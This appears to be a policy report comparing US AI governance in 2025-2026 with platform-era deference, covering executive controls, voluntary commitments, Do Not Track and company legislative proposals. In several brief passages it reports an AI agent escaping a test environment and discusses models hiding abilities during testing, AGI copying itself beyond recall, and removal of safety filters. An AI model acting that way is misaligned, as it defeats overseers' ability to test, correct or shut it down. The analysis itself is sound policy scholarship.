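- Officials are to review every FTC investigation that began under Biden, so that none rests on a theory of liability that unduly burdens AI innovation. They are also to review the FTC's final orders and consent orders (settlements that bind a company for years) and seek to change or cancel any that impose such a burden.
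- Agencies that hand out discretionary money for AI are to consider each state's AI rules, and to limit funds where those rules might make the spending less effective.

The FTC instruction is the clearest case of deference, because the agency already had the power to act and had used it. The funding instruction restrains states, and its effect depends on how much money agencies are willing to withhold.

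Much of the Plan is not deregulatory. It assigns CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. It calls for tighter controls on chip exports and for ways to verify where advanced chips end up. Federally funded research institutions would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their customers. The government would buy language models only from developers whose systems it considered free of "top-down ideological bias", a condition hard to reconcile with leaving companies to their own judgment.

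Cato welcomed the White House's March 2026 proposal to Congress as proof that the administration still believed in the approach that "allowed America to lead in the internet age". It also saw an "apparent hypocrisy", because the White House was asking Congress to stop officials from coercing technology companies over content while it was in a dispute with Anthropic and using federal agencies to influence private speech.

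Since June 2026, even sympathetic observers have disagreed about whether the light touch is still policy. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* took the June 2 order on frontier models as evidence that the administration had "little appetite" for regulation. In *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute praised Trump for rejecting licenses but worried about the government's growing role in identifying frontier models and choosing "trusted partners". On June 26, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* described the supposedly voluntary scheme as involuntary licensing in practice. By then the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, which may explain much of the disagreement.

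### Competing with Europe, then with China

In the platform era, US officials mainly defended American companies against Europe. In February 2015 President Obama told the technology site Re/code that the United States had "owned the internet", and suggested that some European complaints about Google and Facebook were meant to protect European businesses. Members of Congress also used Europe as a warning. Bradford quotes Marsha Blackburn, then a Republican representative from Tennessee, telling a 2012 hearing that Europe's privacy model made revenues fall and innovation stall.

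The warning that regulation would help China was already a favorite before ChatGPT existed, and AI companies and their allies inherited it from the internet platforms. At a 2018 Senate hearing, Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg argued that strict rules on facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. When a House committee debated antitrust bills against the largest platforms in 2021, members of both parties objected that the bills would help China.

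The comparisons with Europe and China support different conclusions, though. Europe was presented as a failure, with many rules and few successful companies, and so as an argument for having fewer rules. With China, the fear is that it might succeed. Cruz himself cites a Chinese plan to embed AI in 90 percent of the economy, which is a poor argument for keeping governments out of the way.

The stakes are also different. Obama was mostly talking about commerce, while Cruz says in the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both* that if China wins, AI "will be a tool for global surveillance and control". Officials who see a technology in those terms have reasons to control it that they never had with social networks.

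People have used the race with China to argue both for fewer rules and for more state control. Inserra argues that restricting American AI companies would not slow their Chinese rivals. In May 2026 Trump shelved an early version of the frontier-model order, partly for fear of handing China the lead, according to Lawfare. Lawfare described the measure as about as mild as a serious response could be, and Sacks had reportedly lobbied against it. But worry about depending on Taiwan for chips also led Congress to pass the CHIPS Act, which subsidizes American factories. Ramzanali cites the act as a successful use of industrial policy.

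Blackburn, now a senator, has proposed an AI bill that Thierer says "flirts with the idea of nationalization" of AI labs. He objects that it would hand China the lead, according to the Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance*. Some on the right are also uneasy about the security argument. The Blaze's *Is China so scary that we must hand over AI* (2026) argues that fear of China is becoming an excuse to put security agencies in charge of AI.

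Whether a race with China justifies light regulation therefore depends largely on how the United States might lose it. Rules that delay American developers do harm if the danger is that they will move too slowly. But if the danger is that China will steal American models or buy the chips to train its own, the government has to restrict what companies sell and to whom. Both dangers could be real, and the administration has acted on both.

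Neither has much to do with how chatbots interact with teenagers or how assistants handle private data. Rules on those subjects might cost companies money, but they would rarely determine who builds the most capable model. The White House's own March 2026 proposal would have left states free to protect children and consumers.

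## The case that the parallel fails

Blumenthal and Thierer disagree about how the platform era turned out, but both treat it as a guide to AI. Other people doubt that it is one. Some argue that the government already controls the most capable models through security powers and the president's discretion, so the danger is arbitrary power rather than neglect. Others argue that AI, unlike social media, could do damage that no later law could repair. Many people who hold one of these views do not hold the other.

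### Control by executive discretion

Adam Conner, who heads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued in August 2026 that the administration now decides what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Congress never explicitly authorized this. Conner concedes that no single step created a licensing system, but thinks the steps together amount to one. Two weeks after export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw its models, OpenAI agreed to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, and Conner assumes OpenAI knew about the withdrawal.

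Conner's examples of abuse are hypothetical. An administration could secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refuse it to the Democrats. A president could also hold back one company's model while approving a rival's in which his family had invested. Conner does cite an actual dispute, the Defense Department's fight since February to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has filed a court brief against the Pentagon's treatment of the company. The foundation considers the administration's approach to AI safety "haphazard at best" and unconstitutional at worst (Noble and McSherry, 2026, *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*).

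The Cato Institute has very different politics from Conner but reaches a similar conclusion. It dislikes the Food and Drug Administration's system of approving drugs before sale and doesn't want one for AI. But the FDA has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, and Congress oversees it. With the frontier models that officials held back in 2026, Cato writes, "no one knows what would make them safe enough to release". It calls the result "somehow worse than a formal licensing process". Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had not published its framework by mid-October, so outsiders did not know which models it covered.

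Conner and Cato want Congress to replace this discretion with a statute. Conner would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, had less faith in statutes. When more companies agreed to government testing in May 2026, it warned that any regulatory choke point would become a political tool for later administrations, and it preferred to keep testing voluntary. In June, however, a voluntary scheme did not stop officials from using other powers, which counts against that preference.

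A less sinister explanation for some of the arbitrariness is that the government lacked suitable powers and had not prepared. In January 2024, Anderljung and Korinek (2024), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, warned that if the Commerce Department learned of a dangerous model about to go on sale, it was unclear what the government could do. Various emergency powers might apply, but Congress had designed none of them for the purpose. Two and a half years later, export controls took two models offline for 18 days, and Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, was still asking for an option between those extremes. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blamed a dismissive attitude to the risks, which had meant "no preparatory work, no hiring of experts", as PYMNTS reports. If they are right, the blunt controls of 2026 are partly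 a result of earlier deference, and people who say Washington is repeating its mistake can cite them as evidence.

J. Benton Heath, a law professor at Temple University, describes something closer to a partnership than to deference in Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*. Under the June 2 order, the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide whether a model's cyber abilities make it a "covered frontier model". The government then gets access for 30 days before the developer gives the model to "trusted partners". The order doesn't define "trusted partners" or set a deadline for public release. Developers help choose the partners and write the framework, and the order mentions no other outside group. Heath thinks this benefits the leading companies because government backing protects them from smaller rivals. One law firm was soon advising companies to approach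 agencies early to improve their chances of selection.

Heath uses "chokepoint state" to mean a government that exerts power by controlling access to key points in economic and information networks. This control lets it reward allies, punish enemies and set rules without ordinary lawmaking. He thinks the practice predates Trump. In the abstract of his longer paper, in Legal Theory Blog's *Heath on the Chokepoint State* (2026), he attributes the techniques to administrations of both parties. He also thinks the June order resembles Biden's controls on chip exports.

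The companies' reactions give Heath limited support. OpenAI's Sam Altman briefly praised the order, but later that month OpenAI sounded more like a company under pressure than a partner. When it limited GPT-5.6, it said it did not want this kind of government access process to "become the long-term default", according to RANE, a risk intelligence company.

The platform comparison depends on which account is right. A developer that needs official approval to release a product is not receiving deference, but one that helps officials write secret rules may be receiving quite a lot of it, even if the rules are strict for everyone else. Heath rejects the choice between regulation and a free market. He writes that "we have never been laissez-faire" and that what matters is who gains power from a given set of rules.

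### What security powers leave alone

The argument about executive power is much weaker outside national security. The June order's cyber test would not identify a chatbot that encourages a teenager to self-harm, a hiring tool that discriminates, or an assistant whose maker sells private conversations. On bias, the administration has taken an interest in what it calls "woke AI", which has little to do with whether a lender's model treats applicants fairly.

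The federal government has also tried to restrain states that might act on these harms, most directly through Trump's December 2025 order against their AI laws. The Center for Humane Technology (CHT), a nonprofit critical of the technology industry, objected that the order had no national framework ready to replace those laws. *CHT's Response to President Trump's Executive Order on State AI Preemption* warned of a "vacuum for accountability" while people were already facing deepfakes, fraud and suicides linked to chatbots.

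Cato's commentary shows that a government can both control AI companies and defer to them. In October, Londono complained in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (2026) that the government's power to sanction AI companies had few clear limits. In November, Londono wrote in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) that heavier AI laws would have to survive a veto from an administration that wanted to keep regulation light. The same administration can block a model's release in June and refuse to sign a consumer protection bill the following spring.

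### Harms that no later law could correct

Collingridge thought that correcting an established technology was slow and costly. Some AI researchers think that correcting advanced AI might be impossible. Mark and Scher (2025) point out in *Governing AI R&D* that governments usually act after a disaster. The United States created the Federal Aviation Administration after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, and Congress passed its main financial reform in response to the 2008 crisis only after unemployment had peaked at 10 percent. Mark and Scher write that a reactive response "may be too late" if an AI system more intelligent than people is pursuing aims its makers never intended.

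Other dangerous industries became safer by learning from their accidents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues that this would fail if the harm were irreversible, because nobody would get to apply the lesson. It adds that a model might hide a dangerous ability while its developer was testing it. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, makes the starkest version of the argument, about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed human abilities in planning, reasoning and independent decision-making. Abiri writes, "We get one chance to align AGI correctly", because such a system might keep backup copies of itself in many places, so that its makers could neither change nor recall it.

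Misuse by people is different because governments could still pass laws after an engineered disease killed millions. But they could not reverse the spread of the model that helped make it. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) notes that nuclear fission takes rare materials and complex infrastructure, whereas an AI model spreads cheaply once its weights, the numbers a developer needs to run it, are public. A company can withdraw a model it offers online, but nobody can recall copies that others have already made. Safety training gives little protection after that. Anderljung and Korinek cite a study that removed the safety filters from one of Meta's open models for less than $200.

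People who think this way tend to look to aviation or nuclear power for a model. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat on the Commerce Committee, did so two weeks after his reelection in November 2026, saying "We regulate nuclear weapons" and "we have regulations before an airplane can go into service" (Gioino, 2026, *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*). He also wanted American AI to be the best in the world, and apparently saw no conflict between that goal and regulation.

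In aviation, the regulator approves an aircraft's design and then its manufacture, and other rules cover pilots, maintenance and landing. For the riskiest AI systems, Anderljung and Korinek propose a "safety case", in which the developer must show a regulator that the risks are acceptable. This is the "guilty until proven innocent" rule that Thierer objects to. Anderljung and Korinek defend it by arguing that the stakes are high and industry knows far more than the regulator. Mark and Scher borrow from nuclear licensing, which requires reactors to have features that prevent accidents. For a frontier model, the equivalent might be isolating it from outside networks and preventing theft of its weights. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) draw on liability rules for nuclear energy and aviation software to address compensation.

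This argument undermines the comparison with platforms, but it does not show that Washington has avoided deference. If there may be no second chance, leaving safety to companies is a worse mistake with AI than it was with Facebook. Abiri himself criticizes governments that drop safety rules to win a race. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the one about executive power, since requiring government approval for every frontier model would give the government the power that the James Madison Institute fears.

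### Doubts about the nuclear comparison and the risk

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that AI has uses across the economy, that it is digital and hard to detect, and that experts disagree about its risks. Private companies also dominate the field, building 51 notable machine learning models in 2023 while governments built two (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* warns that the comparison creates false hopes of stopping models from spreading. CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* warns that it encourages the all-or-nothing thinking of the arms race.

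Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because we learn something by discovering that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. That is a good reason to study nuclear history, but it gives little support for copying nuclear institutions.

Nuclear power and aviation became safer partly because they had accidents. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission updated its rules after Three Mile Island and Fukushima. Regulators can copy this method only if AI failures also leave room to learn, but in that case AI is less different from platforms than the argument claims. The article mentions the counterargument that most AI failures today are gradual and observable. The 2026 hacking incidents involving AI agents are consistent with either view, because people could still learn from them but they happened despite the developers' safeguards.

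Skeptics of catastrophic risk are more suspicious of regulation. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for it on the ground that AI could end humanity, Chastain (2026) replied in *Bernie Sanders Uses AI Extinction Fears to Push for Government Regulation* that his rules could strengthen the monopolies he says he opposes. The worry is reasonable, because a large company can afford tests and lawyers that a start-up can't. Even Anderljung and Korinek accept that their proposals might concentrate the market, and they suggest subsidies for smaller developers and antitrust enforcement to limit this. But a rule that helps incumbents may still address a real danger. And if Heath is right about trusted partners, incumbents can benefit even without legislation.

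Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, argues that there is no single AI to regulate. Lind says lawmakers should treat AI as a tool with separate uses in medicine, commerce or defense and rely mainly on existing law, adjusted where necessary. Lind cites Trump and Lina Khan as unlikely allies, but Khan agrees only in part, having written that the government "can and must pursue any new efforts alongside enforcing existing laws". Sector-by-sector rules suit a hospital diagnostic tool but are harder to apply to a general model that can find software flaws for anyone who asks, because no one sector's regulator is responsible for it.

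### Where the three views part

The three views differ on seven questions. The table gives the answers each view implies, though few supporters have addressed all seven. The irreversibility argument is mainly about harm and includes few forecasts of what the federal government will do, so the last column is based mostly on the argument about executive power.

| Question | Washington is repeating its mistake | The light touch worked | The parallel fails |
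|---|---|---|---|
| Do companies' promises bind them? | Companies weaken promises that become expensive, and nobody penalizes them. | Customers, reputation and the law on deception keep most companies honest. | Companies keep the promises that officials care about, for fear of retaliation. A single broken one could still be disastrous. |
| May states act? | Washington blocks state laws and puts little in their place. | States pass conflicting laws that hurt small developers most. | State laws make little difference to the release of frontier models, which Washington controls anyway. |
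| Who pays for harm? | Victims do, because developers obtain legal protection. | Developers pay for proven harm under ordinary law. | Courts can deal with ordinary injuries, but no company could pay for a catastrophe. |
| Do agencies enforce existing law? | They bring few cases and settle them cheaply. | They can handle most harms with the powers they have. | They act selectively, and hardest against companies out of favor. |
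| Who shapes the rules? | The largest companies do, by lobbying against strict ones. | The largest companies do, by lobbying for rules that burden their rivals. | The White House and security agencies do, with a few favored developers. |
| Can government judge the technology? | It relies on companies' claims because it has not hired enough experts. | It can judge harm that has happened, but not write good rules in advance. | It can stop a release but cannot give consistent reasons for doing so. |
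| Do security controls count as regulation? | Only in part, since they leave consumers unprotected. | Yes, if they decide which products Americans may use. | Yes, and they are the main form that AI regulation now takes. |

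## Company promises and calls for regulation

Online advertisers made a joint promise at the White House in 2012, and AI developers made several in 2023. In both cases Congress had passed no general law on the subject. Chief executives in both industries have also asked for regulation, and the bills that followed show how much their companies would accept.

### Do Not Track

On February 23, 2012, the Obama administration published a "Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights" and announced that the online advertising industry had promised to respect a browser setting called Do Not Track. According to the White House's *We Can't Wait*, the companies that had agreed to comply, including Google, Yahoo, Microsoft and AOL, delivered nearly 90 percent of behavioral ads, which are chosen based on a person's past browsing. The law firm Wiley told its clients in *White House Announces Consumer Bill of Rights*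 that the setting would arrive within nine months.

When the setting was on, the browser added a line to every request for a page or an ad, indicating that the user did not want to be tracked. The line did not block anything itself. Each server had to recognize it and change its own behavior, so its effect depended on what counted as compliance. When the World Wide Web Consortium, which writes technical standards for the web, welcomed the announcement, it explained that it was still trying to build agreement on that definition (W3C, 2012).

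The advertisers had also promised less than the White House announced. Ed Felten (2012), then the FTC's chief technologist, quoted both versions on the standards group's mailing list the next day. The White House said companies were committing to use Do Not Track. The Digital Advertising Alliance, the industry's self-regulatory body, had said only that it would add browser signals to the tools with which consumers "could express their preferences under the DAA Principles". The industry had written those principles, which restricted ad targeting more than data collection. Felten still thought the alliance deserved "tons of credit". Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was also pleased, but said it was "still unclear" how advertisers would respond to the signal.

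The pledge failed because of one condition. The alliance wanted browsers to describe the effect of the choice in consistent language, according to Hunton's *Digital Advertising Alliance Supports Browser Based Choice Mechanism*, and it would honor the signal only from users who had seen such a description and turned the setting on themselves. A few months later Microsoft announced that the next version of Internet Explorer would send the signal by default, and the alliance replied that its members need not honor it. The advertisers had a point, since a signal that every copy of a browser sends is poor evidence of what its user wants, but they also stood to lose a lot of money if the signal worked.

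Negotiations over the standard also failed. Privacy advocates wanted the signal to limit what companies collected, while advertisers wanted to keep collecting data for purposes such as market research. The alliance left the group in September 2013. Because so few companies had adopted the signal, the consortium closed the group in January 2019 without an agreed standard. The administration had promised to work on legislation, but Congress never passed its 2015 draft bill.

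The White House had said that companies pledging to honor Do Not Track would be subject to FTC enforcement, and the trade press repeated this, as in Next TV's *Industry Commits to Enforceable Browser-Based Do Not Track*. But the FTC could punish only a company that said it honored the signal and then did not. In 2013 California required websites to disclose how they responded to Do Not Track, and many complied by truthfully stating that they did not respond.

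Global Privacy Control, launched in 2020, is technically very similar to the earlier signal, but California treats it as a binding request not to sell a person's data. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million in a settlement with the state's attorney general, partly over its failure to act on the signal. The difference in results between the two signals therefore probably comes from the law.

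### The commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments at the White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. Outsiders can easily check whether the companies have kept some of these commitments, but can barely check others.

| Commitment | What an outsider can check |
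|---|---|
| Test models for dangers such as help with weapons or hacking, using both staff and outside experts ("red-teaming") | Partly. Companies publish summaries, but readers can't tell how hard the testers tried. |
| Share information about risks with governments and other companies | Very little. Membership of a forum is public, but what members tell each other is not. |
| Protect unreleased model weights from theft | Very little. A detailed description of the defenses could help a thief. |
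| Pay or reward outsiders who report flaws | Yes. A reward program exists or it does not. |
| Help people recognize AI-generated sound and images | Yes, by testing the output. |
| Publish models' abilities, limits and safety results | Yes, though not whether the reports are complete. |
| Study risks to society, including bias and threats to privacy | Hardly. Almost any research would count. |
| Use AI on society's greatest challenges | Hardly, for the same reason. |

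The July version of the commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company slightly behind the leaders could release model after model without the commitments applying. The September version instead covered models more powerful than the company's own best. Companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

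Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to measure compliance. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own words, and applied them to all 16 companies. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-question pairs. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest. A company earned a point only if it had itself published enough evidence by the end of 2024.

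The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80 and Google at 77. Apple scored lowest at 13 percent, but it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The companies that signed in September 2023 had more than fifteen months and still averaged only 45 percent, compared with 69 percent for those that signed in July 2023.

The weakest area was the security of model weights, where eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks. The paper gives the average as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 in another, but only the lower figure is possible with eleven zeros. Rewards for reporting flaws were also rare, with an average of 34 percent. That result is harder to excuse, because a company may have good reasons to hide its defenses against theft, but a reward program can't work if nobody knows about it.

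These scores measure disclosure, so a company that did the work but didn't disclose it lost points. Others gained points easily. Companies that made no audio or image models passed the questions on labeling such content by default, and Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety groups, even though encryption on its services hides abuse from investigators. The scoring also doesn't compare companies' actions with what they would have done anyway. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, for example, which they also do to sell the models.

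The results partly support both sides. The best-known developers did most of what they had promised, or at least said so in public, as supporters of light regulation would expect of companies with reputations to protect. But nobody had arranged to monitor the promises, and academics did the first full check two years later. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, tailored to each kind of company and publicly verifiable. The White House accord of September 2026 is somewhat better by that standard, because anyone can see whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31.

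### When a broken promise counts as deception

Breaking a promise to the president can violate Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive business practices, though it is not an offense in itself. Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1983, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

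A promise to label AI-generated images could meet this test. If a company told customers that its tool marked every image when it didn't, the claim would be specific, false and probably important to some buyers. A promise to "empower" a safety team is too vague. A promise to the White House to guard model weights falls between the two, because the FTC would first have to find out how good the company's security was, then show that customers relied on the promise.

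A company can also weaken its policy, generally without deceiving anyone, if it announces the change before acting on it, although it may still have to honor what it told existing customers. A first offense usually brings an order to stop rather than a fine. Deception law therefore favors companies that promise little, as it did with privacy policies in the platform era. A statute such as California's S.B. 53 changes this by requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

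### Zuckerberg's request and Altman's

On March 30, 2019, Mark Zuckerberg wrote in The Washington Post that the internet needed new rules and that governments should take "a more active role". The FTC was investigating Facebook over its handling of users' data, and two weeks earlier a gunman in Christchurch, New Zealand, had broadcast a massacre on the site. Zuckerberg asked for rules in four areas:

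- harmful content, with outside bodies setting standards and measuring companies against them
- elections, with political advertising laws that also covered divisive issues
- privacy, with a common framework along the lines of Europe's GDPR
- data portability, so that users could move their information from one service to another

Facebook's record on bills was mixed. Zuckerberg had already endorsed the Honest Ads Act, a bill on disclosure of online political ads, but Congress never passed it. Trade groups that represented Facebook spent 2019 trying to narrow California's new privacy law. A House committee approved a data portability bill in 2021 as part of an antitrust package, and the American Edge Project, a group Facebook funded, campaigned against antitrust bills of that kind.

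Some of the rules Facebook supported would have burdened other companies more. In March 2021 Zuckerberg told Congress that platforms should keep their Section 230 protection only if they had adequate systems for finding and removing illegal material. Facebook already had thousands of moderators, so this condition would have been harder for a small forum to meet. Later, when Congress was considering a duty for platforms to protect children, the company (by then called Meta) backed laws that would require app stores, the main ones being Apple's and Google's, to check ages and obtain parents' consent.

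Sam Altman went further than Zuckerberg had. At Blumenthal's hearing on May 16, 2023, he proposed a new federal agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licenses. Smaller companies would fall below the threshold. He also called for safety standards, including tests for abilities such as copying itself onto other computers, and independent audits of whether models met them. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* had already called that year for independent audits before new systems were released and for public standards on when to stop a training run.

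Altman asked for an authority that could shut his company down, a stronger request than anything in Zuckerberg's 2019 op-ed, which had called for outside standards. But eight days after the hearing, Altman said in London that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI law then being drafted there. He withdrew the threat within days. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed California's S.B. 1047, arguing that Congress should regulate frontier models. It endorsed several federal bills that summer, including one to give the government's AI safety institute a firm legal basis, but none would have required developers to get a license.

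### OpenAI from licenses to limits

By 2025 OpenAI had reversed its position on licensing. In March it proposed that the Trump administration free AI companies from state laws in return for a voluntary partnership with the federal government. In May, at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing, Altman said it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before companies released powerful AI. The White House had changed hands, and nobody in power was offering to create the agency he had asked for two years earlier.

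OpenAI then partly returned to its earlier position. On June 2, 2026, the day of Trump's voluntary order, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) called for a federal law requiring the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year, report serious safety incidents, secure their model weights and protect whistleblowers. Evaluation by CAISI before release would be compulsory for the most capable models, but CAISI's role would be "to conduct evaluations and recommend mitigations—not to approve or block deployments". If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

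The framework also asked Congress to displace state laws on the same risks once the federal system was in place. OpenAI called this "reverse federalism" because Congress would copy what California, New York and Illinois had worked out. In July, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, praised the three states' laws in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026). His praise seems at odds with the company's complaint about state laws a year earlier, but by July the main ones were milder than S.B. 1047.

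Fatima Faisal Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, reviewed the framework clause by clause in a commentary that shares its title. She found the request for preemption much more developed than the tests and auditors meant to replace state law. If Congress passed preemption first, state law would disappear years before the federal system worked. OpenAI also defined safety narrowly, around catastrophic risks, leaving out privacy, fraud and discrimination. She considered that defensible, because catastrophe is the gravest risk, but also convenient for a company that sells consumer products.

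OpenAI's requests became more urgent after a summer of incidents involving AI agents. In September it asked Congress for mandatory rules, including "pre-deployment evaluation gates" (Stanciuc, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, 2026). Five days later Altman said that OpenAI would slow its own development without waiting for Congress (Constantin, *Sam Altman*, 2026). Altman had also proposed a US-led international forum in a July op-ed described in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), and OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* added common measurements and incident reports to the proposal.

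On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers limit how far AI can surpass human abilities, to preserve people's control over their own future. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but passing each threshold should require proof of adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI would measure capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

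Like Altman's 2023 proposal, the new one would require a developer to show that a system was safe before going further. But the 2023 proposal would have let a federal agency refuse permission. Constantin points out that the new one does not say where the first limit would sit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Do Not Track failed because of disagreement over what the promise meant, even though its measure and enforcer had both been announced.

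In September an agent escaped from a closed test environment. OpenAI says it then stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time and that this hurt it competitively, Constantin reports. If so, the pause is better evidence of concern than any of the proposals, though only OpenAI knows how much it lost.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic had asked for stronger government powers than OpenAI had. Eight days after OpenAI published its framework in June, Anthropic published its own, which proposed a testing regime modeled on aviation. It would have let the government block a model that failed testing or withdraw one already in use. Fatima Khan called this a "sharply different answer" from OpenAI's. In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which was much more cautious than its framework.

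Under Anthropic's leaked draft bill, the government could block a model only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the danger also had to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal court. Independent evaluators would check developers' models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

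*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) made the most detailed criticism, comparing Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan House bill introduced in July. Both would displace state laws on frontier models while leaving child-safety laws alone. But under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the lawyer Charlie Bullock predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. A court deciding whether to block a model would have to weigh how blocking it would harm the developer, users and the public, but the draft did not require it to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

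The draft would also have stopped state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, concluded that the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. The Commerce Department could not have written safety standards later, so tightening the rules would have required a new act of Congress. This resembles the error Brad Carson sees in Section 230. Hashim did consider the draft's provisions on company security and on AI that automates AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's.

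Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered within days. He said the draft translated the company's published ideas into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some of what Anthropic wanted. He called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said the company would rewrite it. Mowshowitz (2026) found this answer unsatisfactory in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, arguing that people in Washington read a draft bill as a statement of what its sponsor will accept, so a weak one lowers expectations for everyone else's bills.

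On December 7 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that some congressional offices had asked for the text, but that his team had gone beyond its task and he had not read the result, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. That may well be true, and it makes the draft weaker evidence of what Amodei wants, but the draft is still good evidence of what Anthropic's lobbyists thought the company wanted.

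### Sincerity, delay or advantage over rivals

There are three common explanations for why a company asks for rules. It may sincerely want them, it may hope that talking about regulation will delay it, or it may want rules that burden its competitors more than itself.

A company that sincerely wants regulation should support a specific bill that would restrict it, while the bill has a chance of passing. Public calls for regulation prove little by themselves, because a worried executive and a calculating one could give the same speech. OpenAI's licensing proposal did badly on this test because Altman made it when no bill existed, and the company never backed one that would have carried it out. Its 2026 framework does better, because several of its duties are specific enough for Congress to copy. But many of those duties were already law in California, so OpenAI was partly asking for rules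 it had to follow anyway.

A company that wants to delay regulation will praise it in general, object to each actual bill and prefer whichever lawmaker is least likely to act. OpenAI's conduct in 2024 fits this pattern, since it asked California to wait for Congress, which was nowhere near passing a law. So does much of Facebook's conduct on privacy. Aronoff (2026), in *Sam Altman’s Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, adds that executives benefit when the public discusses their opinions and moral character instead of the regulation of their companies.

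The pattern is less clear after June 2026. In September, OpenAI pressed Congress to act before it adjourned, which a company trying to delay regulation would be unlikely to do. But its executives have also helped fund the opposing case. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reports that Calvin welcomed OpenAI's ideas on audits and incident reports in April, but pointed to Leading the Future, a super PAC that favors industry-friendly policies and counts Brockman among its biggest donors. Election spending is a useful check on what a company says, because it is costly and its purpose is usually clear.

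If a company supports regulation to burden its rivals, the details of its proposal should show it, especially who would have to comply and who already does. Zuckerberg's 2021 proposal on Section 230 is the clearest example, and Meta's support for duties on app stores is another. The evidence about AI companies is weaker. OpenAI's proposed rules would cover only the most capable models, so they would never apply to most start-ups. Fatima Khan replies that audits and compulsory evaluations would still work like a "tollbooth" for a start-up about to reach the frontier. Whether that burden matters depends on where Congress sets the threshold and who pays, and OpenAI specified neither. A company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford an audit, but a long wait for CAISI could hurt it.

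Agreements between developers raise a more serious competition problem. In its framework, OpenAI asks for legal certainty so that frontier developers can work together on safety. Without it, companies that agree to slow down may break antitrust law. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". But an agreement on capability limits could both make AI safer and protect the leading companies, so its effect on competition is weak evidence of why they want it.

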